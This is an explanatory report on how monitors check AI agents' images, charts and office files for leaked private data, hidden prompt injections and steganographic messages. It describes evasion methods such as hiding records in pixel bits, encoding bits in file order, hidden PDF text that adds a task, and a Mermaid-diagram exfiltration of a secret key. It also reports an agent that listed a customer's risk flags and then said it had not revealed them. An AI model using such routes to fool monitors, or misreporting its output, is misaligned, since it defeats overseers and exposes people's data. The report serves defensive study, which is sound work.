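# Checking images, charts and files produced by AI agents for leaks, embedded instructions and hidden messages

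## What a monitor must look for in images, charts and files

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. Much of their output is no longer plain text. An *artifact* is any non-text output of an agent, such as an image, chart, slide deck, spreadsheet, PDF or audio clip. The *overseer* is the person or organisation responsible for what an agent sends out, and a *monitor* is the software or model that checks artifacts for the overseer. Checking an artifact is harder than proofreading a message because a file can contain a lot that doesn't appear on screen when someone opens it.

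Suppose a company asks an agent to turn its customer database into a quarterly sales report. This reporting agent writes code that draws a bar chart as a PNG image, puts the chart in a slide deck, and produces a PDF to circulate. A planning agent then reads all three files and orders stock based on them. The planning agent is a *downstream agent*, meaning one that reads an artifact another agent made or passed on. A manager looking through the slides may see nothing wrong with the report, which has sales by region, a short commentary and a logo.

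### Three problems and four places

The report could expose private data. The chart might label its bars with customers' names instead of the regions the manager wanted, or the deck might include the whole table used to make the chart. If someone with no right to those data opens the file, the data have leaked, whether or not anybody intended it.

An artifact can also contain text that steers the planning agent. For example, the reporting agent might copy a customer's comment from a database onto a slide, and if the comment reads like an instruction, the planning agent may carry it out. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text or image content as an instruction although it came as data. The instruction, or anything else an artifact carries, is the *payload*.

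The report could also hold a message for one chosen receiver. *Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking object so that nobody else notices it. The *cover image* is the picture before the message is hidden in it, and the *stego image* is the picture afterwards. A monitor can look for an injected instruction because it has to be legible to a model that knows nothing about it in advance, but a hidden message only has to be legible to a receiver who knows the method. A *watermark* is a signal put into an output with similar techniques, but for the honest purpose of making the output's origin detectable later. A *provenance record* serves the same purpose openly, as signed data attached to a file that state who or what made it and how it was edited.

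Each problem can sit in the visible content, in the pixel values, in the file's structure and metadata (data about the file, such as its author or date), or in the order and timing of several files. For the sales report the combinations look like this:

| Place | Private data exposed | Instruction to the planning agent | Message for a chosen receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content | Customers' names on the chart's axis | A customer's comment on a slide that reads as an order | An agreed choice of bar colours |
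| Pixel values | Names in a grey barely darker than the background | Text too faint for a person and legible to a model | Customer records in the lowest bits of the chart |
| Structure and metadata | The full customer table inside the deck | Text in the PDF that no page displays | Data in a part of the PNG that viewers skip |
| Order or timing | A burst of reports that gives away a deal before its announcement | An instruction split across several files | The sequence in which ten charts go out |

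Most checks cover only a few of these cells. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) software converts text visible in an image into machine-readable text. *Data-loss prevention* (DLP) software scans outgoing material for recognisable secrets such as card numbers, passwords or names from a protected list. Using both is a sensible way to catch customers' names on the axis, but they don't detect data hidden in the lowest bits of the chart. *Caption-based review* judges an image from a written description, so it also depends on what the description includes.

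### How a file stores a picture and how a model reads it

A PNG image is a rectangular grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number, a *sample*, for each of its colours, usually red, green and blue, and all the samples of one colour together form a *channel*. Adler, Boutell and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, allow between 1 and 16 bits per sample. Eight is a common choice and gives each colour 256 levels, from 0 to 255. The capacity of a chart of 1024 by 1024 pixels follows by multiplication:

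- 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pixels
- 1,048,576 × 3 channels = 3,145,728 samples
- 3,145,728 × 8 bits = 25,165,824 bits, or about 25.2 million

Changing the lowest bit of a sample changes its value by only one, for example from 200 to 201, and nobody looking at a bar chart will see the difference. The chart has 3,145,728 samples, so their lowest bits can hold 393,216 bytes (384 KiB), enough for more than 3,900 customer records of 100 bytes each. PNG compression is lossless, so every bit reaches the recipient intact unless a program along the way re-encodes or resizes the image.

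That figure is a maximum, and a careful sender would stay well below it, because *steganalysis*, the statistical detection of hidden messages, is generally easier when a message alters more of the picture. A chart is also a fairly poor place to hide a message. Its background is typically one flat colour, so a program can flag a white area whose samples vary between 254 and 255, even though it looks white to a person. Photographs hide messages better because they contain natural noise.

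A PNG file holds other sections besides the pixels, which the standard calls chunks. A viewer must be able to decode the four critical types to draw the picture. The ancillary types may hold written comments, the time of the last change, camera data in the EXIF format, or private data in a software maker's own format. A viewer can skip an ancillary chunk it doesn't recognize and still show the same picture. Editing the image may not remove this material, because Adler and colleagues define a PNG editor as a program that preserves unmodified ancillary information wherever possible. In an animated PNG, the still picture that a simple viewer displays need not be a frame of the animation, so two programs can show different pictures from the same file.

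*Vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text, process an image in patches rather than sample by sample. OpenAI says in its guide to image inputs that several of its models cover a picture with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The 1024 by 1024 chart becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each with 3,072 samples. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for its Claude models, so the same chart takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. Such a model can describe the bars and read the labels, but nothing in this procedure equips it to report that a particular sample was 201 instead of 200.

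OpenAI and Anthropic also shrink large images before their models process them. At its "high" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reduces a 2048 by 2048 pixel image to 1600 by 1600. Anthropic reduces a 3840 by 2160 image to 2576 by 1449 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456 by 819 for its other models. This can make small print illegible. A monitor and a planning agent with different size limits may therefore work from different versions of the same chart, and the monitor's clean verdict then applies only to the version it received. Both companies say their models do not receive file metadata. A vision-language model that receives only the image therefore cannot check the metadata, so the overseer needs another program to open the file and list what is in it.

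Models receive PDFs, slide decks and spreadsheets in different forms. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide explains that a vision-capable model receives a PDF as both extracted text and a picture of each page, and Anthropic's *PDF support* page describes the same arrangement for Claude. The text and picture may differ, because the extracted text can include words that are not visible on the page. OpenAI extracts only the text from slide decks, leaving out embedded images and charts. For spreadsheets, it extracts up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary.

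A monitor that receives the sales report deck by this route doesn't get the chart, so it would pass the deck even if the chart were full of customers' names. OpenAI recommends converting such files to PDF first, which lets the monitor see the chart. But the file that goes out is the original deck, and a customer table inside it may be missing from the PDF that the monitor checks.

### Destination, content and capacity

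The difficulty is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service, which is a program that someone else owns. The customer can see wrong results if the service does its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem* and listed ways around the obvious safeguards. The service can leave a file where its owner will find it, open and close files in a pattern that another program observes, or vary the load it puts on the machine.

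The example closest to a sales report is the bill, which the service's owner has to receive and in which the service can encode data. A strict bill format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. His scheme classes the bill as a *legitimate channel*, separate from storage that both sides can reach and from *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication at all. A chart with records encoded in its pixels would also be a legitimate channel under this scheme, though later writers commonly call such a channel covert too.

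Some of Lampson's remedies suit AI agents better than others. Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would defeat the purpose of an agent that has to deliver a report. A second rule requires the customer to confine any program that the confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. In the sales report example, strict checks on the reporting agent lose much of their value if the planning agent can read everything and send mail to anyone. With *masking*, the caller determines everything that goes into the channel. The nearest equivalent for a chart is probably a trusted plotting program that draws agreed regional totals in fixed fonts and colours, so that the agent cannot control individual pixels. The agent could still tamper with the totals, but the overseer can compare them with the database.

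Lampson also allowed for a customer who tolerates some leakage and only limits how much a channel can carry. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes this capacity limit from two more familiar controls. Destination control restricts where a file may go, for instance through a list of approved recipients. Content control, such as DLP software, looks for recognisably bad material in the file. Capacity limits matter a great deal for agents because an ordinary-looking chart with no recognisable secret, sent to an approved recipient, can pass both controls and still carry customer records in its lowest bits.

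Capacity control limits how many bits a sender could get through, whatever they mean. One way to do this is with a *sanitizer*, a tool that alters or rebuilds an artifact to destroy hidden content while keeping its visible use. Metere proposes a monitor that sanitizes outgoing media. The *residual capacity* is the number of hidden bits that a receiver can still recover after the defence has acted. It cannot reach zero for the whole system, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a file or not sending it. An agent that sends N distinguishable images can also encode up to log₂(N!) bits in their order. For ten charts, that is about 21.8 bits, which is enough for a six-digit code that no inspection of a single chart would reveal.

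Closer inspection is limited partly by the *false-positive rate*, the share of clean artifacts that a check wrongly flags. If a company's agents send out 10,000 charts a day and ten carry a hidden message, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it also catches all ten real cases, only one alarm in eleven is genuine, and the staff who handle the alarms will soon learn to dismiss them. Metere goes further and considers the general task of telling real media from disguised data intractable, because a sender can adjust a file to satisfy whatever statistic the detector uses. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. It applies most clearly to a sender who knows the detector, and content checks remain worthwhile against other senders.

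### Accidents, hijacked agents and agents that hide things themselves

How useful a check is depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it, and who. Nobody is trying to defeat it when a leak is accidental. For example, a reporting agent with access to a whole database may put too much of it in a chart, leaving names in visible text that OCR can read or in an embedded table that a file inspector can list. Accidental leaks are also the easiest of these cases to study. Without needing a theory about the agent's motives, a tester can plant marked records in a database, give the agent an ordinary task and count how many of the records appear in its output.

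A hijacked agent serves an outsider who has got instructions into its context, perhaps through a web page, a document or a malicious add-on. Metere assumes that this attacker knows which defences are in place, chooses an encoding to evade them, and has an accomplice watching the agent's output. The evidence for the general threat is solid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and concludes that attackers actively exploit weaknesses in agents' tools and in the add-ons around them. It cites ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in a browser extension for Claude, and an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. These cases show that the threat to agents in general exists outside the laboratory, but they don't establish how often attackers use images or PDFs.

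There is least evidence for agents hiding messages on their own initiative, for example to coordinate with another agent without the overseer noticing. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in text. One agent had to pass a secret number to another, while a regulator agent between them blocked any message with numerical content. The sender and receiver started with no agreed code and had ten rounds to develop one, with feedback after each attempt. They failed in all ten runs. The sender's clues were either so explicit that the regulator blocked them or too vague for the receiver to understand.

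It is debatable how reassuring this is. Huang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind those of late 2026. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that stronger models also failed to hide short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but succeeded once they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on an encoding. *NEST* (2026) found only the simplest forms of hidden reasoning, in toy counting tasks, but also found that capabilities are rising. Deliberate instruction may not be necessary, since according to *Steganography in Large Language Models*, hidden collusion between models can emerge indirectly when training or selection happens to reward it.

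These experiments mostly test whether a model can hide something in its own wording, which is hard. Hiding something in an image is much easier, because an agent with a code interpreter can use an ordinary program to set exact pixel values. The receiver would still need to know where to look, so the failure to agree on a code in the number-passing test remains relevant. None of the four studies documents a deployed agent hiding a message in an image or file on its own initiative.

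## Private data in plain view in agent outputs

When agents leak private data by accident, the data is usually in plain view. Two studies from 2026 measured how often agents pass on private data they come across in a task, one using synthetic screenshots and the other using ordinary office tasks.

### Copying private text out of images

*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models copy private text from an image into a tool call, the structured request an agent makes to save a note, send an email or use another program. Its 500 synthetic images show user interfaces, chats, documents, forms and dashboards. Some contain invented personal data of eight types, including card numbers, passwords and API keys (strings that give a program access to an online service). Others contain harmful requests written as ordinary text.

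The agent test used 100 of these images, with ten from each family for each kind of content. In the note-capture scenario, the model could save useful details from a screenshot for later automation. In the external-handoff scenario, it could email content that needed action to a fixed operations inbox. Each run was a single step with simulated tools, so no email went out.

Wang and colleagues counted a leak when the exact private string appeared in the tool call, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. They did not count paraphrases, inferences or partial copies such as "her card ends in 4412", so the rates are a lower bound on disclosure. The table gives the percentage of runs in which personal data leaked, with and without a system prompt instruction not to transcribe such data.

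| Model | Note, no warning | Note, warning | Email, no warning | Email, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.7 | 6.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 72.0 | 6.0 | 74.0 | 4.0 |

Without the warning, 309 of 392 valid runs (78.8 per cent) leaked personal data. When the same models had a web search tool instead, only 2 of 200 runs put personal data into a query, probably because a card number is no use in a search.

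The high rates partly reflect the task. Nobody had told the models that the data were off limits, and a model asked to keep a form's useful details will tend to include the private ones. The warning cut leaks to 8 of 399 runs, but mostly because the models stopped doing the task. They made no tool call in 94.2 per cent of the warned runs, and the share of runs that used the tool without leaking fell from 17.3 to 3.8 per cent. The warning was much less effective against harmful requests in the images, which models copied into tool calls in 85.5 per cent of runs without the warning and 52.6 per cent with it.

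In 306 of the 309 leaking runs, the private string was in the tool call but not in the model's visible reply, so a monitor that read only the reply would have missed them. The test covers images going into an agent, so it gives little evidence of how often agents put private data in the charts they draw. It does suggest that, in the sales report example, the planning agent may well copy customers' names into its own emails if they are on the chart.

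### Routine tasks with no attacker

The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes ran a joint test that is closer to real office work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe twelve routine tasks, such as onboarding employees, handling refunds, booking a flight and writing public help pages from internal support records. The agents had email, calendars, databases and code repositories that also held plenty of data irrelevant to the task. The tasks covered five categories of risk:

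- **Data awareness:** the agent fails to recognise inherently sensitive material, such as a password.
- **Audience awareness:** it gives information to the wrong recipient.
- **Policy compliance:** it breaks a stated rule on handling data.
- **Data minimisation:** it retrieves or passes on more than the task needs.
- **Access boundaries:** it goes into systems or records outside the task.

The institutes tested two large closed models (A and B) and one large open-weight model (C), none of which they named. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model scored the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, such as whether an email contained an API key.

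Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the models met 74 to 94 per cent of the correctness criteria and roughly 80 to 100 per cent of the safety criteria. Only 16.7 to 58.3 per cent of runs in Singapore's environment and 15.0 to 35.0 per cent in Korea's met every criterion. A run could also fail through an ordinary mistake such as a missing attachment, so these figures don't show how often the models leaked data. The share of runs with no safety failure ranged from 36.5 to 100 per cent.

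Agents that completed a task correctly did not always handle data safely. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. Models A and C met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs, but none of their runs was fully safe. All of Model B's runs were safe. The two environments gave noticeably different scores for the same models and tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

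The agents were generally good at recognising passwords and API keys. They did worse when a user pressed them or when the sensitivity of a fact depended on context. For instance, agents writing public summaries from internal records left in customer information that they should have anonymised. In one refund case, an agent stated in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then listed them in its reply to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. A monitor therefore has to inspect the output itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

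### Matching a file against its recipient

The basic check for visible leaks has three steps:

1. The monitor renders each page, slide or image as the recipient will see it and runs OCR, which returns the words and their positions.
2. It searches the text for secrets and personal data. Fixed patterns find card numbers, a trained detector finds names and addresses, and a lookup in the company's own database finds known customers.
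3. It compares each item with a list of what the named recipient may see, and then passes the file, masks the item or holds the file for a person.

OCR has to run on the image itself, because a written description of the image may leave out a name. OCR cannot find data that the file stores but does not display.

Ordinary scanners often lack the third step. One of the Korean tasks, in which the agent has to split a customer's record between two partner companies, shows why it is needed. The first partner sets up the contract and may see the payment status but no name or address. The second delivers the goods, so it needs the name and address but must not see the contract details. A scanner that treats addresses the same way for every recipient would either block the legitimate delivery request or let the address leak to the first partner.

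The first step, reading the text with OCR, misses some identifying information. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) marks 11,954 items of such information on 500 pages of business documents, and classes names, contact details and reference numbers that lead to a person as critical. Of 4,280 critical items with a usable transcription, Amazon's Textract failed to recover 14.6 per cent and the open-source Tesseract 17.9 per cent. If Textract's misses were independent, it would find every item on a page with eight critical items only 0.854⁸ ≈ 28 per cent of the time. In practice misses probably cluster on poor-quality pages, so Textract would find every item on a larger share of pages.

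In 262 of Textract's 623 failures, the OCR text was at least 80 per cent similar to the true value. A monitor that already has the customers' names and tolerates small spelling errors could in principle catch these, which would lower the miss rate to about 8.4 per cent but cause more false alarms.

Many of these pages are scans, and a freshly made slide with sharp black type should be easier to read, but OCR can still miss coloured text. *AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) describes a tool for removing identifying details from security reports, which found 13 of 21 items in a PDF containing screenshots. Five of the eight misses were OCR failures, and the example given is dark blue text on a purple background. An agent that picks its own chart colours could easily create the same problem, though a test on a single document can't show how common it is.

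Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured masking, and their headline result looks much worse. Even the best systems left at least one critical item exposed on 96.8 per cent of pages. An item counts as protected only if the system labels its type correctly and draws a box that fits it tightly. When a looser fit is allowed, the exposure rate for GPT-5.5, which could crop and zoom using a code interpreter, falls to 77.5 per cent.

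A monitor that only decides whether to hold a file doesn't need to draw tight boxes around private data. If we ignore type labels, GPT-5.5 with the interpreter failed to box 2,549 of 4,315 critical items tightly enough, but only about 23 of those had no overlapping box. Some of the overlapping boxes may belong to neighbouring text, so the number of items missed completely may be higher. The result still suggests that a current model is far better at flagging a page than at redacting it.

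### What a chart reveals without names

A chart can disclose private data even when no name appears on it. A label such as "chief counsel, Oslo office" identifies one person to anyone who knows the company. An outlier can also identify someone. If a plot of pay against tenure has only one point at 31 years of service, colleagues will know whose it is. Facts that look harmless separately can identify a person when combined. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) cites research in which the merchants and dates of four card purchases were enough to identify 90 per cent of 1.1 million people.

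Small groups are the easiest case to work through. Suppose an overseer lets an agent plot average salaries by team, on the grounds that averages are not personal data:

| Team | Staff | Average salary |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 22 | 78,000 |
| Sales | 14 | 61,000 |
| Finance | 5 | 70,000 |
| Legal | 1 | 148,000 |

In a chart of average salary by department, the Legal bar shows the exact salary of the company's only lawyer. Leaving the number off the bar hardly helps. If the axis runs from 0 to 200,000 over 500 pixels, each pixel stands for 400, so a careful reader can recover the salary to within a few hundred. In a team of two, each member can work out the other's pay by doubling the average and subtracting their own.

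Two charts that are each acceptable alone can also disclose a salary when combined. If Finance grows from five staff averaging 70,000 to six averaging 75,000 the next quarter, the newcomer earns 6 × 75,000 − 5 × 70,000 = 100,000, provided nobody else's pay has changed. A rule that drops groups of fewer than five would remove the Legal bar but pass both Finance bars. To catch this, the monitor needs the headcounts and the earlier charts sent to the same recipient, neither of which is in the image.

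### Reading a chart back into numbers

*Chart-to-table extraction* recovers the underlying table from a picture of a chart. A monitor can use a vision-language model to extract the table, then compare its rows with the aggregates that the overseer approved. It flags any group that is not on the approved list and any value that differs by more than a set tolerance. This would catch an agent that plotted individual salaries instead of team averages, but it would miss the Legal bar, which matches the approved table exactly. The check on group size therefore has to come before approval.

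Models recover the structure of simple charts well, but the values less accurately. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash got the rows and columns right for 194 of 200 charts. When it filled in a complete table, its average error was 1.3 per cent if the values were printed on the chart and 7.2 per cent if they were not. In a further test of a wider range of models on 3,600 charts without printed values, the best general-purpose model, GLM-4.5V, had an average error of 5.9 per cent of the largest value in the chart. On the salary chart, an error of that size would be about 8,800, or 14 per cent of the Sales bar.

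Accuracy also depends heavily on the model and the type of chart. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) tested models on 1,000 charts of World Bank data, again without printed values, and scored the extracted tables out of 100 on labels and values together. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8, Claude Opus 4.6 61.0 and GPT-5.1 51.3. Gemini scored 95.2 on grouped bar charts but only 79.2 on area charts, where filled regions overlap or stack. These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so a monitor built today would probably do better.

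At this level of accuracy, a monitor can use a tolerance of perhaps 10 per cent to find unapproved groups and grossly wrong values. It cannot find small changes, such as an agent shifting each total by 1 per cent to encode a message. Repeated readings help a little. Berkane and colleagues took the median of up to 20 extractions per chart, which raised the scores of all five models they tried it on by 0.8 to 8.1 points. Disagreement between readings also gives some warning of errors, though its correlation with accuracy is modest (between −0.30 and −0.37). If a model misreads an axis the same way every time, the readings will not disagree. Redrawing the chart from the plotted data with a trusted program is a better check when the overseer can obtain that data.

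### Data-loss prevention after OCR

Once OCR has turned an image into text, ordinary DLP software is nearly enough to catch exact copies of known secrets, but not all private data. Wang and colleagues calculated that a filter given each private string in advance would have blocked all 309 tool calls that leaked personal data without the warning. That result follows from their definition of a leak, but a company that scans for entries in its own customer database is in a similar position because it also knows which strings to look for.

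DLP software is less dependable when it has to recognise private data by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on documents from a large collection of scans. Microsoft's open-source Presidio found 97 per cent of the documents containing US Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format. Google's DLP service found 93 per cent, Amazon's detector 77 per cent and Microsoft's Azure service 70 per cent. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven sensitive types in the audit, and their address detectors did not distinguish a home from an employer's office. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues also found that Google's service had no category for any of their reference numbers, such as policy or case numbers.

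Converting a page to text also loses its layout. In tests on shopping pages, Zhao found that a language model flagged harmless footer text as sensitive because OCR had misread it, and that on crowded pages the model missed fields that mattered. A detector trained directly on page images scored 0.753 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 0.357 for the best method that worked from extracted text.

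Better OCR would not solve the remaining problems. In one of the Singapore tasks, the agent has to leave out a remark about possibly suing another company when it sends that company the meeting notes. The remark contains no name, number or password that a DLP rule could match. In the salary chart, OCR returns "Legal" and the numbers on the axis, but the lawyer's salary appears only as the height of a bar.

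A model that judges the output against specific criteria can handle the first of these cases. In a human review of about a tenth of the runs, Baek and colleagues found that their judging model agreed with people on 99.3 per cent of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. But people had written concrete criteria for each task. For the legal remark, the judge was given the forbidden sentences. An overseer who wants similar reliability has to decide in advance what each recipient must not learn, which is much more work than switching on a DLP product.

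## Files that hold or send more than they show

Most office formats can hold a lot of data that never appears on the page, and scanning the rendered page won't find it. Some files also contact an outside server when someone opens them, so just viewing a diagram can leak data. To deal with either problem, a monitor has to inspect the file's contents and control the program that displays it.

### What a file stores beyond the page

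| File | What it can store besides the visible page |
|---|---|
| PDF | A text layer separate from the drawn page, attached files, comments, author and software names, earlier versions of edited pages |
| Slide deck | Speaker notes, hidden slides, objects beyond the slide's edge, cropped-out parts of pictures, the workbook behind a chart |
| Spreadsheet | Hidden sheets, rows and columns, comments, the source data of summary tables, values copied from linked workbooks |
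| SVG image | Comments, covered or transparent text, shapes outside the frame, scripts, addresses of outside images |
| Interactive chart | Every plotted record, extra fields for pop-up labels, scripts, addresses of outside code libraries |

Files in the current Word, PowerPoint and Excel formats are ZIP archives, so a monitor can list a file's parts without displaying it. In the sales report, the list might include a workbook behind the bar chart. When someone pastes a chart from Excel, PowerPoint can store the whole workbook with it, including sheets the chart doesn't use, such as the customer table.

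An interactive chart is a small web page whose script draws the graphic in the reader's browser. Suppose an agent plots a histogram of the salaries of a company's 42 staff. A PNG of the histogram contains only the heights of the bars. Some charting libraries sort the values into bars when the page opens, so an interactive version made with one of them contains all 42 salaries, and anyone can read them in the page's source. SVG files store a drawing as text instructions instead of pixels, so anyone can read their contents in the source too.

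A PDF can still contain text that has been deleted from the page. Some programs save a change by adding it to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version intact. If an agent deletes customers' names and saves the file this way, the names are hidden from readers and OCR, but a program can still recover them. A name covered with a black box can also be recovered if it remains in the text layer.

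Even security agencies often leave hidden data in the files they publish. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 PDFs from such agencies. The agencies had sanitized 24 per cent of them before publication, and only 8 per cent to the strictest of the study's levels.

A serious breach at the Police Service of Northern Ireland in August 2023 came from a worksheet that an employee overlooked in an Excel file. *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024), issued by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, describes how it happened. Someone had asked how many officers and staff the force had at each rank or grade. The employee worked out the figures in a file that began as a download of data on the whole workforce from the personnel system, then deleted every worksheet tab on the screen except the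 one with the answer. Excel shows only a limited number of tabs at once, and three dots beside the last one were the only sign that the original download was still there.

The head of workforce planning, the official handling the request and the communications department all looked at the file, and none of them noticed the dots or knew what they meant. The official attached the spreadsheet only because he or she could not copy the table into a letter. The file stayed on a public website for about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The extra worksheet listed the surname, initials, rank, department and location of 9,483 people, including officers in covert roles.

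Within a week, the police said they were confident that dissident republicans, who target police officers, had the list. By mid-October the force's threat management group had received 4,024 referrals, though more than 800 were duplicates. The ICO counted over 6,000 claims for damages but had seen no evidence of physical injury from dissident republicans. It fined the force £750,000, reduced from £5.6 million under its policy on public bodies.

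The head of workforce planning had checked the visible table for accuracy and relevance, but even a perfect check of that table could miss the leak. A script that counted the worksheets would have found two instead of one. Counting worksheets would not catch every leak, though. The ICO also points out that a pivot table, Excel's tool for summarising records, can store the records it summarises, and double-clicking the summary brings them back. The PSNI often answered requests with pivot tables, so even deleting the right worksheet might not have removed the data.

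### The sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Hidden content can also change what a downstream agent does. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two versions of a PDF algebra quiz. Both showed the same five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version had extra material in its text layer, which software reads when it extracts text from a PDF, but a comparison of the rendered pages found no visible trace of it. Most of the additions were conspicuous in the extracted text. One directed any AI solver to identify itself, another involved a cryptographic signature, and a third was a line from *The Shining*. Two of the visible problems also appeared in reverse order in the extracted text. The last addition was a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

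Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. Both agents solved the problems on the page when given the clean quiz, and also correctly solved the sixth problem when given the altered one.

Both assistants noticed the oddity. Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex stated that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not as instructions, but still solved the problem. Both ignored the conspicuous additions and followed the visible order of the questions.

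Howard recorded one run for each assistant and version, four answer sheets in all, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It also didn't control how each assistant processed the PDF. It does show that a file can add to an agent's task without containing anything that looks like an attack. A filter that searches for suspicious commands is unlikely to flag a quadratic equation. The equivalent in the sales report would be an extra row in a table of stock to reorder, which a planning agent could act on without following any instruction.

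A test on a web page gave a more favourable result, though with blunter instructions. Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers, five of them hidden. Text extraction dropped two of the hidden instructions and passed on the other four, including white text on a white background, as ordinary page text. Saxton queried the page through three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right collection days and price, reported the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them.

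The results of the two tests are compatible. In both, the models refused orders unrelated to the job, and Howard's assistants also accepted an item that looked like part of the job. Both tests are very small, and other models or wording could well produce different results.

Saxton doesn't rely on the models' good judgement, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". Once any part of Saxton's system has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run. According to Saxton, this adds one program start to each tool call and requires a small record of what each run has read. The planning agent would be harder to restrict this way, since its job is to read the report and then order stock. The overseer would have to split the job, with one agent reading the report and passing a few checked figures to another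 that places the order. Even then, a false figure that looks plausible could get through.

### Comparing the extracted text with the page

A monitor can easily find hidden text in a PDF by comparing the text visible on each page with the text layer. It runs OCR on each rendered page, extracts the text layer separately with the position of every word, and matches the two word by word. Any word in the text layer with no counterpart on the page is hidden text.

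OCR errors complicate this, because an error rate of 1 per cent produces about four false mismatches on a page of 400 words. The monitor can flag only runs of, say, five or more unmatched words, though some false alarms will remain where OCR errors cluster. It would then miss a hidden name of two words, and Howard's sixth problem is barely long enough to be flagged.

A second method avoids OCR. The monitor deletes a piece of text from a copy of the PDF, renders the page again and checks whether the image has changed. If it hasn't, the text was invisible, perhaps because it was white on white, behind a picture or off the page. This method works badly on searchable scans, which normally have a layer of invisible text over a photograph of the page, so the test would flag every word. OCR comparison handles these scans much better because the invisible words should match the photographed ones.

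The monitor needs to compare positions as well as words, because a check of the words alone would miss the reversed order of the two problems in Howard's quiz. Words that appear on the page but not in the text layer are usually harmless, and often come from labels inside a chart that the PDF stores as an image.

Some hidden text serves a legitimate purpose. Image descriptions, for example, let blind readers use a document with a screen reader, and a rule that deleted all text that OCR doesn't find on the page would remove them. The monitor could instead show these descriptions to a reviewer or check them against the images. Or it could leave the original file unchanged and give the downstream agent only the text that OCR finds. The agent would then have received the five algebra problems, along with any OCR errors.

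The comparison covers only pages and their text. To open attachments, read metadata or recover earlier versions, the monitor needs a list of the file's parts. Spreadsheets have no fixed page to compare with, so the practical substitute is to list every sheet, row and column, each marked as visible or hidden, and compare that list with what the overseer expected the agent to deliver.

### Diagrams that send data when displayed

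Mermaid is a language for describing diagrams in plain text. An agent writes lines that name the boxes and arrows, and a renderer draws them. A box can also contain a picture from the web, which the renderer requests from the address in the text. The server at that address receives the whole address, including any data the agent has written into it, so data can leak even if the server returns no picture.

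Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, tested this as part of a study of eight widely used coding agents, which they did not name. In their demonstration on one agent, the user asked it to fetch issues, the reports and requests that people post about a software project. One issue contained an injected instruction. The agent read a secret key from a file outside the project, then wrote a Mermaid diagram with the key in an image address. When the program drew the diagram, it requested the image and so sent the key to the attacker's server. The user had approved nothing and could not stop the image request before the diagram appeared.

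If a server accepts web addresses of 2,000 characters, one address can carry 1,500 bytes of data, enough for fifteen customer records of 100 bytes each. This assumes the sender uses an alphabet of 64 symbols, so that each character carries 6 bits and the whole address carries 12,000. A diagram with several images could send more.

Lee and colleagues found that another party had already reported the Mermaid flaw. Public vulnerability records describe the same kind of leak in Cursor, an AI code editor, and suggest that fixing it took more than one attempt. OpenCVE's August entry, *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), lists version 1.3 as the fix. MITRE's October entry, *Cursor* (2025), lists every version up to 1.6 as affected, because people had bypassed an initial fix, and gives version 1.7 as the repair. Both entries add that a malicious model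 might trigger the leak at will, which matters to overseers worried about the agent itself as well as outsiders.

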